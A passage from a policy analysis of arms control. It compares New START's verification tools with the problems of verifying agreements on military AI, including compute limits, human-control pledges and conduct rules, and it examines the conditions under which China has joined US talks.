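Negotiators first had to agree how to count warheads. The 1991 START treaty multiplied the number of launchers by a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. New START instead counted the actual number of warheads on each deployed missile. This was more accurate but harder to check, because satellite images can show silos but not how many warheads each missile carries.

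Under New START, the United States and Russia each declared twice a year how many warheads they had deployed, in total and at each missile and submarine base. They also kept a shared database of the location and serial number of each missile and bomber. They notified each other when they moved one between sites, and gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory. In the treaty's first ten years they exchanged 21,727 notifications, or about six a day, and carried out 328 inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*.

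Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were at bases with deployed weapons, where the hosts first listed the number of warheads on each missile. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. The other eight were at places such as storage and repair sites. CFR notes that the negotiators even agreed to let inspectors bring flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape".

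Repeated random inspections are likely to catch large-scale cheating, even if each one checks only a single missile. Suppose, for illustration, that a country secretly put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles. One inspection would have a 10% chance of finding one of those missiles, and ten would have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance. At ten inspections a year, the chance would reach 96% after three years. This assumes that the cheater can't remove the extra warheads before the inspectors arrive, which is why the notice had to be short.

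Satellites and other national intelligence still supplied most of the information, as the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains. The years without inspections or Russian data showed how much these sources can establish alone. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but said it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year.

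This much uncertainty can be tolerable. American officials have traditionally asked whether they would detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond, not whether they would detect every violation. The State Department did not conclude that Russia's violations threatened American security. An AI agreement would have to meet the same standard, but a small violation may matter much more if one hidden program can run on thousands of weapons.

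### What changes when the weapon is software

A trained AI model is a file, so unlike a missile, it can be in many places at once. A technician can copy it in minutes and send it to a thousand drones overnight. Engineers can compute a digital fingerprint for the file, much like a serial number, and use it to prove that a model is the one its owner declared. But the fingerprint can't show that no other models exist, and it changes whenever somebody retrains the model.

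The same program can serve both civilians and soldiers. Software that finds damaged roofs in drone footage after a hurricane could, with some retraining, find military trucks under trees. An agreement covering every such program would open much of the civilian economy to foreign inspectors, but states could easily evade one that covered only programs labeled as military.

Software updates can make inspection results out of date. Under New START, the United States agreed to give B-1 bombers that no longer carried nuclear weapons a visible feature that distinguished them from nuclear bombers. Converting them back would have taken time and work that the Russians might have noticed. By contrast, if a drone's software stops it from attacking without permission, its owner could remove that restriction with an update after the inspectors leave.

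Inspectors also can't measure software the way they measure warheads. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors distinguished the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that no comparable instrument can detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. Researchers are learning to interpret what happens inside a model, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

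| New START tool | What it showed about nuclear forces | What it could show about military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rules | How many launchers and warheads were deployed | How many large data centres or drones of one type exist, but not how many copies of a program |
| Data exchanges | Where each missile and bomber was | Where large groups of chips are, and what their owners say they are doing |
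| Notifications | Movements between declared sites | Planned training runs and drone exercises, but not every software update |
| On-site inspections | Whether one missile matched its declaration | Whether chips or weapons match their declarations that day |
| Satellites | Silos, submarines in port and bombers | Data centres and their power supplies, but not what the chips are computing |

How much these gaps matter depends on what an agreement limits.

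| What the agreement limits | What an inspector could observe | How a party could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Chips, power use and computing records | Hide a data centre, or reach the same ability with less computing |
| Specific weapons | Size, range, sensors and warheads | Install forbidden software after the inspection |
| Specific uses, such as nuclear launch | Procedures, staffing and physical gaps between systems | Show inspectors one system and use another |
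| Conduct in a crisis | What ships, aircraft and drones actually do | Break the rule and blame a malfunction |

### Limiting the size of training runs

A limit on training runs is the closest thing in AI to a limit on launchers, because the biggest runs need a lot of equipment. Consider an illustrative run of 10²⁶ operations, on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so finishing in 100 days would take:

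10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 × 100) ≈ 29,000 chips

If each chip and its cooling used 1.4 kilowatts, the run would need about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes use. A foreign intelligence agency might well notice the building, its power lines and the purchase of so many chips. The same chips and 100 days give very different results for a targeting model, again with made-up but plausible figures.

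| Illustrative task | Computing needed | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Train a large general-purpose model in 100 days | 10²⁶ operations | 29,000 |
| Train a narrow targeting model in 100 days | 10²² operations | 3 |
| Use the targeting model on 400 images a second | 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second | 1 |

One chip could search about 35 million images a day, so counting an army's chips would be almost useless for finding out whether it uses AI to choose targets. A limit on training would not stop the army from adapting an existing large model.

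Even the large run might be hard to identify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) noted that the biggest developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips. A 29,000-chip military run could be hidden inside a known commercial data centre. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the think tank RAND, describe six ways to verify an agreement on AI, which they call layers. Each country would declare its large data centres and what it ran on them. Inspectors would then check that the declarations were true and complete.

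Two of the six layers of verification would rely on people in other countries' AI programmes, one through protected whistleblowing and the other through staff interviews. Another would use ordinary intelligence work. The remaining three are technical. Chips could keep secure records of their own work. Devices on the cables between chips could copy the traffic, so that inspectors could compare it with what the owner declared. For the last layer, sensors could measure electricity use while a separate, trusted computer repeated small parts of the declared training run to check whether the results matched. If the declared work accounted for only 70% of the electricity, the owner would have to explain the rest.

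The technical layers must protect secrets, much as New START's covers hid the design of warheads while inspectors counted them. In one method, both sides first examine a testing program. The developer's model and the inspectors' tests then go into protected hardware in encrypted form, and the hardware outputs only a short result, such as pass or fail. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of hardware with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology non-profit. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined attacker could break the versions now on sale.

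They acknowledge other limits. Their scheme covers work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, and they accept that smaller systems may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Nobody has yet built or properly tested many of the devices, and a country could probably get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblowing and interviews could start sooner, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A few officers in a secret Russian or Chinese laboratory would be much less likely to talk than a large commercial workforce. Even perfect verification of a rule wouldn't show that the rule made anyone safer.

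*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* makes a more hopeful case for limits on computing for military systems alone. It suggests that computing may be more closely tied to danger in military AI than in AI generally, and proposes research to find out. This could be true of systems that plan whole campaigns, but it seems unlikely for targeting software, where the dangerous program may need little computing.

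A fixed cap would also weaken with time. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that AI would keep improving as developers found better data and algorithms. If, for example, the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, the 29,000-chip run would need only about 1,100 chips after three years. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips.

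The time available to respond to cheating might shrink as well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in advanced AI development between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. In the model, computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a cheater can catch up faster the longer the pause has lasted. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch the leader, but after two years it would need less than six.

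With Gan's assumed costs and benefits, the deal is worth keeping for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, while doubling it makes the deal unworkable from the start. Gan chose these inputs for illustration, and the cost of monitoring leaves out the danger of revealing secrets, which makes inspections so hard for a country with a small arsenal. The direction of the result is therefore more convincing than the exact durations. Governments could slow the process by limiting chip production, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but adding this to an agreement would be very expensive.

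Finke also considers how a country should be able to withdraw from an agreement. Four months' notice might be enough, since the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken about that long. That would give rivals some time to build data centres of their own. But a country that cheats instead of withdrawing gives no notice, so the exit clause can't replace monitoring.

### Limiting specific weapons

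An agreement on autonomous weapons would be easier to check if it limited hardware. Inspectors can measure a drone's length, fuel capacity and explosive charge, and they can count the drones at a base. They can't easily tell whether a drone will wait for a human order before attacking. A radio link shows that a person could control the drone, but the drone may also be able to attack when the link fails. Armies have a strong reason to want that ability because enemies jam radio signals.

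Governments could agree not to put nuclear warheads on drones, whatever software the drones use. Inspectors could check selected drones with radiation detectors, as they once checked missiles. The difficulty would be political rather than technical. Russia has already developed a nuclear-armed underwater drone, so it would probably refuse.

Limits on hardware would not restrict most autonomous weapons. A small drone built for farmers can carry a grenade, and an agreement that tried to count all such drones would fail quickly. Large, expensive machines would be easier to limit, such as uncrewed submarines that might search for an enemy's missile submarines. A country could count these in port by satellite, and a ceiling on them might ease some of the fear that AI creates about the survival of second-strike forces.

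### Could anyone check a human control pledge?

All the P5 have now promised some form of human control over nuclear weapons, but their promises differ. In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Russia said human judgment plays a decisive role. China said people must take ultimate responsibility and weapons must remain under human control. The American wording covers advice to the president, which the US-China statement in Lima did not.

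The governments have not agreed on what "human control" or "human in the loop" means, and SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) found little clarity about either term. For example, an officer who must turn a key whenever a computer shows a green light is in the loop, but most people would say that the officer controls very little. The Arms Control Association reported in July 2026 that the main nuclear powers were not discussing how to put their promises into practice.

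A more specific promise would be easier to check. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) proposes "firebreaks", barriers that prevent automated systems from leading to nuclear use without human approval. For example, governments could keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch systems. In principle, an inspector could check whether a cable connects the two and watch a crew go through a launch drill.

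Such an inspection would reveal secrets that could help an attacker. Technicians could also reconnect the systems later or show the inspectors fake ones. Kimball's other suggestion, regular reports to a group of government experts, would be much easier to accept. Each government could explain how many people must approve a launch, what information they see, and what happens if the computers fail. The experts couldn't prove that a report was true, but they could ask about gaps and compare the report with what intelligence agencies know.

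An article in War on the Rocks proposes a limit on the probability of an accidental nuclear launch instead of relying only on promises of human oversight. This would cover all causes of an accident, including bad advice from software. But if the limit were one accidental launch in 10,000 years, a government would need about 30,000 years without an accident to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that it met the limit. It would therefore have to rely on models of its command system, but a former head of the Pentagon's AI centre wrote for the Arms Control Association that no current simulation captures the whole system in a real crisis.

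Rules on AI advice are the hardest to check. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for banning AI from making nuclear launch decisions and notes that an earlier proposal to require a human in the loop did not mention AI advisers. Kimball would also forbid using AI to select nuclear targets. A planner could break that rule on an ordinary office computer without anyone outside the room knowing.

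People may eventually reveal what inspectors can't find. After the Cold War, former Soviet officers helped outsiders learn about Dead Hand, a semi-automatic retaliation system. But this took years, and a government trying to prevent an accident needs to know much sooner.

### Can an uncheckable pledge still be worth having?

The Lima pledge was easy to make. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Biden and Xi would never have let AI decide on a nuclear launch. This is probably true of both leaders, and it is a reason to worry less about verification, because inspections matter most when a government would gain by cheating. If no leader wants to give up the decision, a promise to keep it may hold without inspections.

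A government that fears a surprise attack might want retaliation to be automatic, which would give it some incentive to cheat on a pledge that forbids this. But an automatic system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so a government that hid its system to conceal the violation would lose much of the benefit.

A pledge can also affect people inside a government. An officer who objects to a new automated system can point out that it conflicts with the president's promise, and a contractor might not propose the system at all. The US Congress has adopted a statement of policy that requires human action in carrying out nuclear decisions. In 2021 the NSCAI, an American commission on AI and national security, urged Washington to affirm that only people can authorise nuclear use and to seek similar promises from Russia and China. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former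 American officials, describes the US-China pledge as only a starting point.

The worst precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned an entire class of weapons without a system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. Soviet leaders thought the weapons might be useful, and they could hide the work in laboratories that looked civilian. Most military uses of AI also look potentially useful and could be hidden in civilian-looking work. A ban on autonomous targeting that can't be verified would therefore deserve much less trust than an unverifiable promise about who decides to start a nuclear war.

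Governments should also avoid giving up anything important in return for a pledge of human control. A false pledge would do limited harm if every country still kept a second-strike force and questioned its own alarms, but it could do far more if a country relaxed those precautions because it believed the pledge.

### Cold War agreements that needed little checking

Some Cold War agreements worked with few or no inspections because each side could see for itself whether the other was complying. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

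The message was useful because Soviet forces could see the aircraft but could not tell the reason for the flight. The US-China AI incident channel could likewise explain the presence of a program that escapes onto a foreign network. Neither side has to reveal its weapons or software to set up such a line.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 governed how American and Soviet ships and aircraft behaved around each other. They had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding, and either navy could have mistaken a dangerous manoeuvre for an attack. The agreement required ships to keep clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at each other. Naval officers from the two countries met every year to review complaints. Inspectors did not need to board ships, because the affected crew could see what had happened and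 often had photographs.

Agreements that restrict conduct are probably the best model for autonomous weapons. They could require uncrewed vessels to stay a certain distance from missile submarines' home ports, or ban flying armed drones directly at the other side's ships. These rules would apply whether a person or a program was steering, so nobody would need to define AI or read its code. The agreement should also say that a government is responsible for its machines even if they malfunction. Otherwise, governments could excuse any violation as a malfunction.

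A similar agreement with China has had mixed results. In 2014 Washington and Beijing signed rules for encounters between their ships, and they later added rules for aircraft. In 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years. Rules of conduct can prevent accidents between crews who want to avoid them, but they are much less effective when a government is using the danger to send a message. They would still be useful for autonomous systems, because engineers could program them into a drone before an encounter, when no one is frightened or angry.

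An AI centre could borrow the staffing, standard message formats and secure equipment of the nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow. The United States and Russia could also use those centres to handle AI incidents. China doesn't belong to that system, so it would need a new office or an addition to its AI channel.

Launch notices are perhaps the most successful of these measures. A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to announce launches of long-range missiles in advance, and another from 1989 covers major strategic exercises. The State Department (2023) said the United States was still sending both kinds of notice. The notices reveal little that the other side's satellites wouldn't soon detect anyway, and a government that fails to announce a launch is very likely to be caught.

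Russia and China signed their own launch notification agreement in 2009 and extended it for ten years in 2020. China therefore accepts this kind of transparency when it trusts the other government enough. It also gave the United States some warning before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Under a regular US-China arrangement, Beijing would repeat something it has already done, without revealing how many missiles it has or where it keeps them.

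The closest equivalent for AI would be a notice before a large drone exercise, or before a test in which an AI system might affect foreign networks. The other side could see whether the exercise took place. Notices about software updates would be much less useful, because the other side couldn't confirm the updates and armies make too many of them.

Notices also have to reach the people who need them. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message didn't reach the Russian radar crew. The crew reported a possible missile attack, and Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before officers realised that the rocket was moving away from Russia. An AI incident message could fail in the same way if it got no further than a trade ministry.

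In a more ambitious plan, the United States and Russia agreed to build a centre in Moscow where their officers would share warnings of missile launches in real time, but they never finished it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has suggested resuming work on it. Such a centre could be particularly valuable if AI systems begin to sort warnings, because the officers could compare an alarm with data from different sensors. But a government might feed the centre false data before an attack, so neither side could rely on it alone.

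### Does the nuclear analogy mislead?

Critics of the nuclear analogy think it encourages governments to look for things to count. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* uses nuclear weapons as its main model but also gives much of the case against doing so. Governments built the first nuclear weapons, while private companies lead AI development. Nuclear weapons programmes need large physical facilities, but small teams can make important advances in AI. Negotiations can take years, and the technology may have moved on by then.

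The same paper suggests that biological weapons could be a closer parallel. Many private and public laboratories do biological research, the knowledge has spread around the world, and most of the work has peaceful uses. Decades of talks have not produced a system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Military AI could be even harder to verify, because software is easier to copy and conceal than a laboratory.

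A nuclear test or launch is a clear event, whereas many military uses of AI have no obvious line between acceptable and dangerous. A government also may not know how its own AI system will behave in a real war. It could therefore break an agreement on safe behaviour without meaning to, which is rarely a problem with limits on missiles.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), an earlier paper by Baker, offers the best reply. It reports that the strongest widely used verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear agreement had no known major failures, though weaker earlier systems did. This supports "qualified optimism" about checking rules on AI that needs enormous computing power, as long as governments prepare in advance. That optimism doesn't extend to a targeting program on a laptop, which worries the critics most.

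Nuclear verification took a long time to become as thorough as New START's. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963. Verification of the 1972 limits on strategic weapons relied on satellites and other national intelligence, and the two countries didn't accept regular inspections of their missile sites until the 1987 INF Treaty. New START's inspections were the result of decades of work, so it is unfair to expect the same of a field as new as military AI.

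The critics' strongest argument against the nuclear analogy is that AI develops quickly. Satellites could still count missile silos after 15 years of negotiation, but a cap on training runs could lose much of its value within three years. Waiting for a complete treaty before agreeing on anything is therefore risky. The analogy is least misleading for Cold War agreements that regulated conduct each side could observe, since a ship about to ram another is equally visible with or without a captain.

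## What would bring China into wider talks?

China seems unlikely to join three-way nuclear cuts in the next few years under any current proposal. It is much more likely to accept two-way talks, an agreement on giving notice of missile launches, or a shared promise about AI and nuclear weapons, especially if Xi Jinping has approved the idea himself. Washington could also offer something China badly wants, such as limits on missile defence, but that would be a far bigger concession for the United States. Pressure might give American negotiators something to trade, but so far it has mostly added to Chinese officials' reasons for building more nuclear weapons.

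### American and Russian restraint first

In February Kimball proposed that the United States and Russia keep to New START's limits, resume two-way talks, and then press China, Britain and France to freeze their forces. China would face fewer American warheads and could no longer complain that the largest nuclear powers were adding to their arsenals. Washington would give up the option of deploying more warheads, and Moscow would give up a similar option. In *A New Strategic Reality*, an interview with the Russian think tank PIR Center, Kimball estimated that the United States could deploy several hundred more warheads, and conceivably 1,000, over the next two to four years (Zubenko, 2026).

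US and Russian restraint might slow China's build-up, but it probably wouldn't bring China into wider talks by itself. New START limited both countries for 15 years, and China's arsenal still grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, according to *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025). Those limits, however, were far looser than the "drastic" cuts Beijing demands and did not cover missile defence. China also held its nuclear consultation with Washington nine months after Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's part in New START, so it does not need the other two to be on good terms before it will talk. Alexandra Zubenko, the Russian researcher who interviewed Kimball, thought China would most likely not join within the one year Putin's offer covered.

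### A freeze on launchers

Kimball's freeze would hold each country at its present number of launchers, just under 800 each for the United States and Russia and about 550 for China. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he also proposed that all five powers pledge not to put more warheads on existing missiles and bombers. Countries can count each other's launchers by satellite much more easily than warheads, so the launcher freeze would need little inspection.

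China would do better under a launcher freeze than under a warhead freeze, because it has about 69% as many launchers as the United States but only 17% as many deployable warheads. Under a launcher freeze, it could also keep adding warheads. Its 550 launchers, with an average of two warheads each, would carry 1,100, more than Washington expects China to have by 2030. The pledge on warheads is meant to prevent that, but nobody could check it properly without inspections. It would also take away the United States' main advantage, a large reserve of stored warheads. Negotiators would have to decide whether putting a missile in an empty Chinese silo counts as an addition.

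An equal ceiling of 800 launchers would let China build 250 more, so Washington should prefer the freeze. Beijing may see a freeze as a trap. Wu writes that Chinese officials learned from the history of test bans that the superpowers restrict an activity once they have finished with it themselves. The 1996 test ban, for example, locked in a large American lead in testing. But China signed that treaty, in the same year it carried out its last tests. It might likewise accept a freeze on launchers once it has built the force it wants.

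### Accepting that China can retaliate

Wu wants Washington to accept "mutual vulnerability", meaning that each country could retaliate after the other struck first and that neither should try to change that. Zhao (2022), in *Why the United States Should Discuss Mutual Nuclear Vulnerability with China*, argued for at least discussing it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* also favours it and notes that China has long sought such an acknowledgement. If Washington accepted mutual vulnerability, Chinese planners might worry less about a disarming strike and see more value in reducing risks together.

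The statement would not require the United States to give up any weapons, but Japan and South Korea might wonder whether the United States would still risk a nuclear war to defend them. Chinese leaders might also feel freer to use conventional force against Taiwan. Critics add that the statement would reward China for its build-up.

Washington has never made such a statement about China, so there is no direct evidence of how Beijing would respond. The statement would be hard to believe while the Pentagon planned to target new Chinese silos and build a national missile shield. According to Peczeli and colleagues' summary of his work, Li Bin reports that Chinese scholars already think American behaviour contradicts American requests to discuss strategic stability. A statement without military restraint could therefore worry allies and still fail to reassure China.

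### No first use

China proposes an agreement on no first use of nuclear weapons. Its 2024 paper asked the nuclear powers for either a treaty or a political statement, according to an official briefing reposted by Pan African News (2025). An article in Asia Times suggests this may be the most concrete proposal available for reducing nuclear risk. Tong Zhao, cited by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), thinks Beijing mainly wants the United States to commit to mutual vulnerability. If so, asking for no first use is largely the same as asking for that commitment.

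Under a no-first-use pledge, American allies would lose part of the protection they rely on, and Russia would have to stop threatening NATO with first use. So far only Russia has made the pledge, and only to China.

Washington would give up much less by discussing no first use than by accepting it. Putting it on the agenda would give Chinese officials a reason to attend, and the Americans could ask for something in return, such as an explanation of the new silo fields. It would also be well worth asking for an official version of a statement made at unofficial talks in March 2024. Chinese participants said there that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan, according to Reuters' *US and China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years* (2024).

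### Limits on missile defence

Zhao (2020) suggested that the United States and China jointly study whether American defences could stop North Korean missiles without threatening China's ability to retaliate. The answer depends mainly on how many interceptors the United States has and how many missiles they would face. If a deal allowed 50 interceptors and the defenders fired four at each incoming missile, they could engage about 12 missiles. That might be enough for a small North Korean attack, but most of the missiles in a large Chinese attack would not be intercepted.

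Interceptors in orbit are harder to deal with because they circle the planet and can't be reserved for one country. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) reports that Chinese participants at an unofficial meeting in July 2025 also feared that Golden Dome's space-based interceptors could destroy satellites. A ban on such interceptors would meet both concerns, and each side could watch for violations by tracking objects in space.

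Limits on missile defence are probably the most valuable concession Washington could offer, and they would benefit Russia too. They would also require Donald Trump to give up much of Golden Dome, a project he has championed. Kimball points out that it won't be finished before Trump's term ends, which leaves time to negotiate. But limits might not end China's build-up. China kept a small arsenal during the 30 years of the ABM Treaty and for well over a decade after the United States left it, so missile defence can be only part of the explanation.

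### Launch notices and other small steps

Participants in the July 2025 meeting of American and Chinese experts in Shanghai also suggested missile launch notices, rules for incidents at sea and in space, and more contact between the armed forces. Launch notices look the most promising, because China already has an agreement on them with Russia and Washington would have to give up almost nothing.

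Even so, China has been reluctant to negotiate measures like these. Wu attributes this to a tradition that puts the ability to retaliate first and uses secrecy to help protect it. China's State Council Information Office argues that no risk-reduction measure suits every nuclear power, and calls it hypocritical to create crises while asking for risk reduction. Anna Péczeli, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, thinks most proposals of this kind are disconnected from the actual security environment. A launch notice could still keep someone from mistaking a test for the start of a war, though it wouldn't prevent a war over Taiwan.

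China could usefully conduct a "fail-safe" review without any negotiations. In such a review, a government examines its own safeguards against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. The United States carried out reviews in 1990–92 and 2022–24. According to NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026), Chinese and American experts discussed the idea in Beijing in October 2025 and agreed that a review needs no treaty or verification and that governments need not share the results. The drawback is that Washington might never learn whether China had done one.

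### Does pressure help?

American officials who favour pressure argue that China will bargain only when refusing looks worse. In March, Thomas DiNanno told senators that the United States would "vigorously compete", according to The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026). The best precedent is the dispute over intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Soviet negotiators walked out in 1983 when new American missiles arrived, but they returned in 1985, and a 1987 treaty banned such missiles. By then the Soviet Union had a new leader who wanted to spend less on weapons, so it is hard to say how much the American missiles contributed.

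Wu argues that threats and public criticism confirm the Chinese belief that arms control is a tool for holding China back. In 2020 the American envoy Marshall Billingslea put small Chinese flags on the table at talks with Russia. China had declined to attend and never joined. Kimball calls this a publicity stunt and says they were the wrong flags. *China's 2026 Legislative Agenda* (Tracking People's Daily, 2026) reports that the Communist Party's newspaper ran a commentary in March 2026 saying that China would not fall into an American arms control "trap".

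The effect of a US build-up would depend on how China responded. Wu counts 320 silos in China's three new fields. Aiming two warheads at each would take 640, and some American hawks want to deploy roughly that many additional warheads. If China then dug 100 more silos and left them empty, American planners would need another 200 warheads. China can probably dig silos more cheaply than the United States can deploy warheads to target them, so the United States would be unwise to start this contest.

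The threat of nuclear testing is even weaker. If American tests ended the moratorium, China might gain more than the United States, because its weapons designers have more to learn from testing.

Tighter chip controls don't seem to have stopped China from talking, since Xi agreed to the Shenzhen dialogue three days after Washington tightened them in November. But they are awkward to bargain with, because China gains nothing by talking about warheads if Washington intends to keep the controls whatever happens, and lifting them would help the Chinese armed forces obtain better AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, a courtesy that would require little of either.

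This year's quiet talks on suspected Chinese nuclear tests offer evidence both for and against public pressure. Washington made its accusation publicly in February, and Chinese officials later met Americans to discuss it, so pressure may have helped. In October, however, Christopher Yeaw repeated the charge at the UN in a presentation that several diplomats called "confrontational". The next day, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), senior Chinese officials denied a CNN report that China had proposed mutual visits to nuclear laboratories. If Beijing had made the offer, the publicity gave it a reason to back away.

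Pressure gives Washington leverage only if American officials say what China would get in exchange for talking. As of late March, according to Kimball, they had not formally proposed nuclear arms control talks to Beijing.

### When China talks and when it stops

China has accepted some American proposals for talks and refused others, which gives a small number of cases to compare.

| Case | Format | Leaders' part in it | What Washington wanted from China | Result |
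|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear talks, 2020 | Three-way | None | Talks about limits | China stayed away |
| Nuclear consultation, November 2023 | Two-way | Xi met Joe Biden the same month | A discussion | One meeting, then suspension in July 2024 over Taiwan |
| AI talks, May 2024 | Two-way | Xi and Biden had agreed to hold them | A discussion | One meeting |
| Human control pledge, November 2024 | Two-way | Xi and Biden made it | One sentence | Agreed |
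| Strategic stability dialogue, April 2026 | Not settled | None known | Talks on nuclear policy | "No interest" |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Two-way | Xi and Trump agreed to it | Exchanges of views and an incident channel | Agreed |
| Nuclear risk dialogue, November 2026 | Three-way | Xi, Trump and Putin agreed to it | A discussion | Agreed, but with no date |

In every case where China agreed, its leader was involved or about to meet the American president, and the commitment was modest. Because these two conditions occur together, the cases can't show which matters more. Leaders also tend to announce agreements that officials have already prepared, which would make their involvement look more important than it is. Still, Zhao gives a plausible reason why the leader's involvement might matter. He wrote that China's arms control experts are scattered and have little influence, so they need at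 least a symbolic endorsement from Xi before a serious discussion can start.

Two-way talks have a better record than three-way ones, but Shenzhen shows that China does not always reject them. China may object mainly to three-way talks about limits, in which it would be the weakest party.

Equal status is harder to measure. Chinese officials could hardly feel like equals in a negotiation that began with flags set out to embarrass them. By contrast, the Lima pledge committed both countries to the same wording, and China is nearly level with the United States in AI. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insists on reciprocity in the AI talks and says China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that Washington alone had defined (AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

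Linking talks to trade may help but does not seem necessary. The AI talks of 2026 began alongside trade consultations, while those of 2023 and 2024 did not.

Disputes over Taiwan can clearly disrupt nuclear talks, since China gave American arms sales to the island as its reason for suspending them. But Xi made the Lima pledge only four months later. He may be more willing to suspend meetings between officials than to pass up an agreement at a summit.

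In these cases, China and the United States were also better at starting talks than at continuing them. Neither the nuclear consultation of 2023 nor the AI talks of 2024 had a second round. Ryan Hass, a former White House official, called the 2024 AI meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas about the agenda (*From Geneva* (Hass, 2026)). Officials could agree on the agenda before the first meeting and use that meeting to set dates for the next two. Beijing could still cancel those later meetings, but it would have to do so openly.

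These seven cases are not independent, and they exclude any secret offers and refusals. They are enough to suggest a sensible first offer, but not to predict whether China would accept it.

### What the unofficial talks have kept going

American and Chinese experts have met often, while official talks have been intermittent. A third group, separate from those in the Shanghai meeting and the fail-safe talks, met in Beijing in December 2025 to discuss nuclear deterrence, AI and crisis prevention. The American participants included Rose Gottemoeller and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Chinese participants included a retired senior colonel and a researcher from the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. According to CUSEF (2025), a Hong Kong foundation that supported the meeting, participants from both countries generally agreed that talks among the P5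 were worth exploring.

The meetings continued in 2026. In May, American and Chinese experts agreed that stabilisation was the most realistic near-term aim for relations, according to *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization* (Thornton and Sparkman, 2026). In July, NTI and two Chinese organisations held nuclear security talks near Beijing (NTI, 2026).

Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security between October 2019 and June 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The Chinese and U.S. governments held one official round in the same period.

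Experts who meet regularly can prepare ideas and train people, though they can't commit their governments and may come to agree with each other more than their governments do. Wu says that semi-official meetings, which serving officers could attend, gave officers from China's missile force some of the knowledge and confidence they would need for formal talks. The Pentagon stopped funding the meetings in 2019 because official talks were making no progress. That was a poor reason, since unofficial contact is most useful when official talks are stuck. Restoring the money would cost very little and would not require Chinese leaders to announce anything.

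As far as the organisers' accounts show, no Russians attended any of these meetings. The fail-safe group has suggested a workshop in 2026 or 2027 for experts from all the P5 countries, which would start to bring Russian experts in.

### Could the AI talks lead to nuclear ones?

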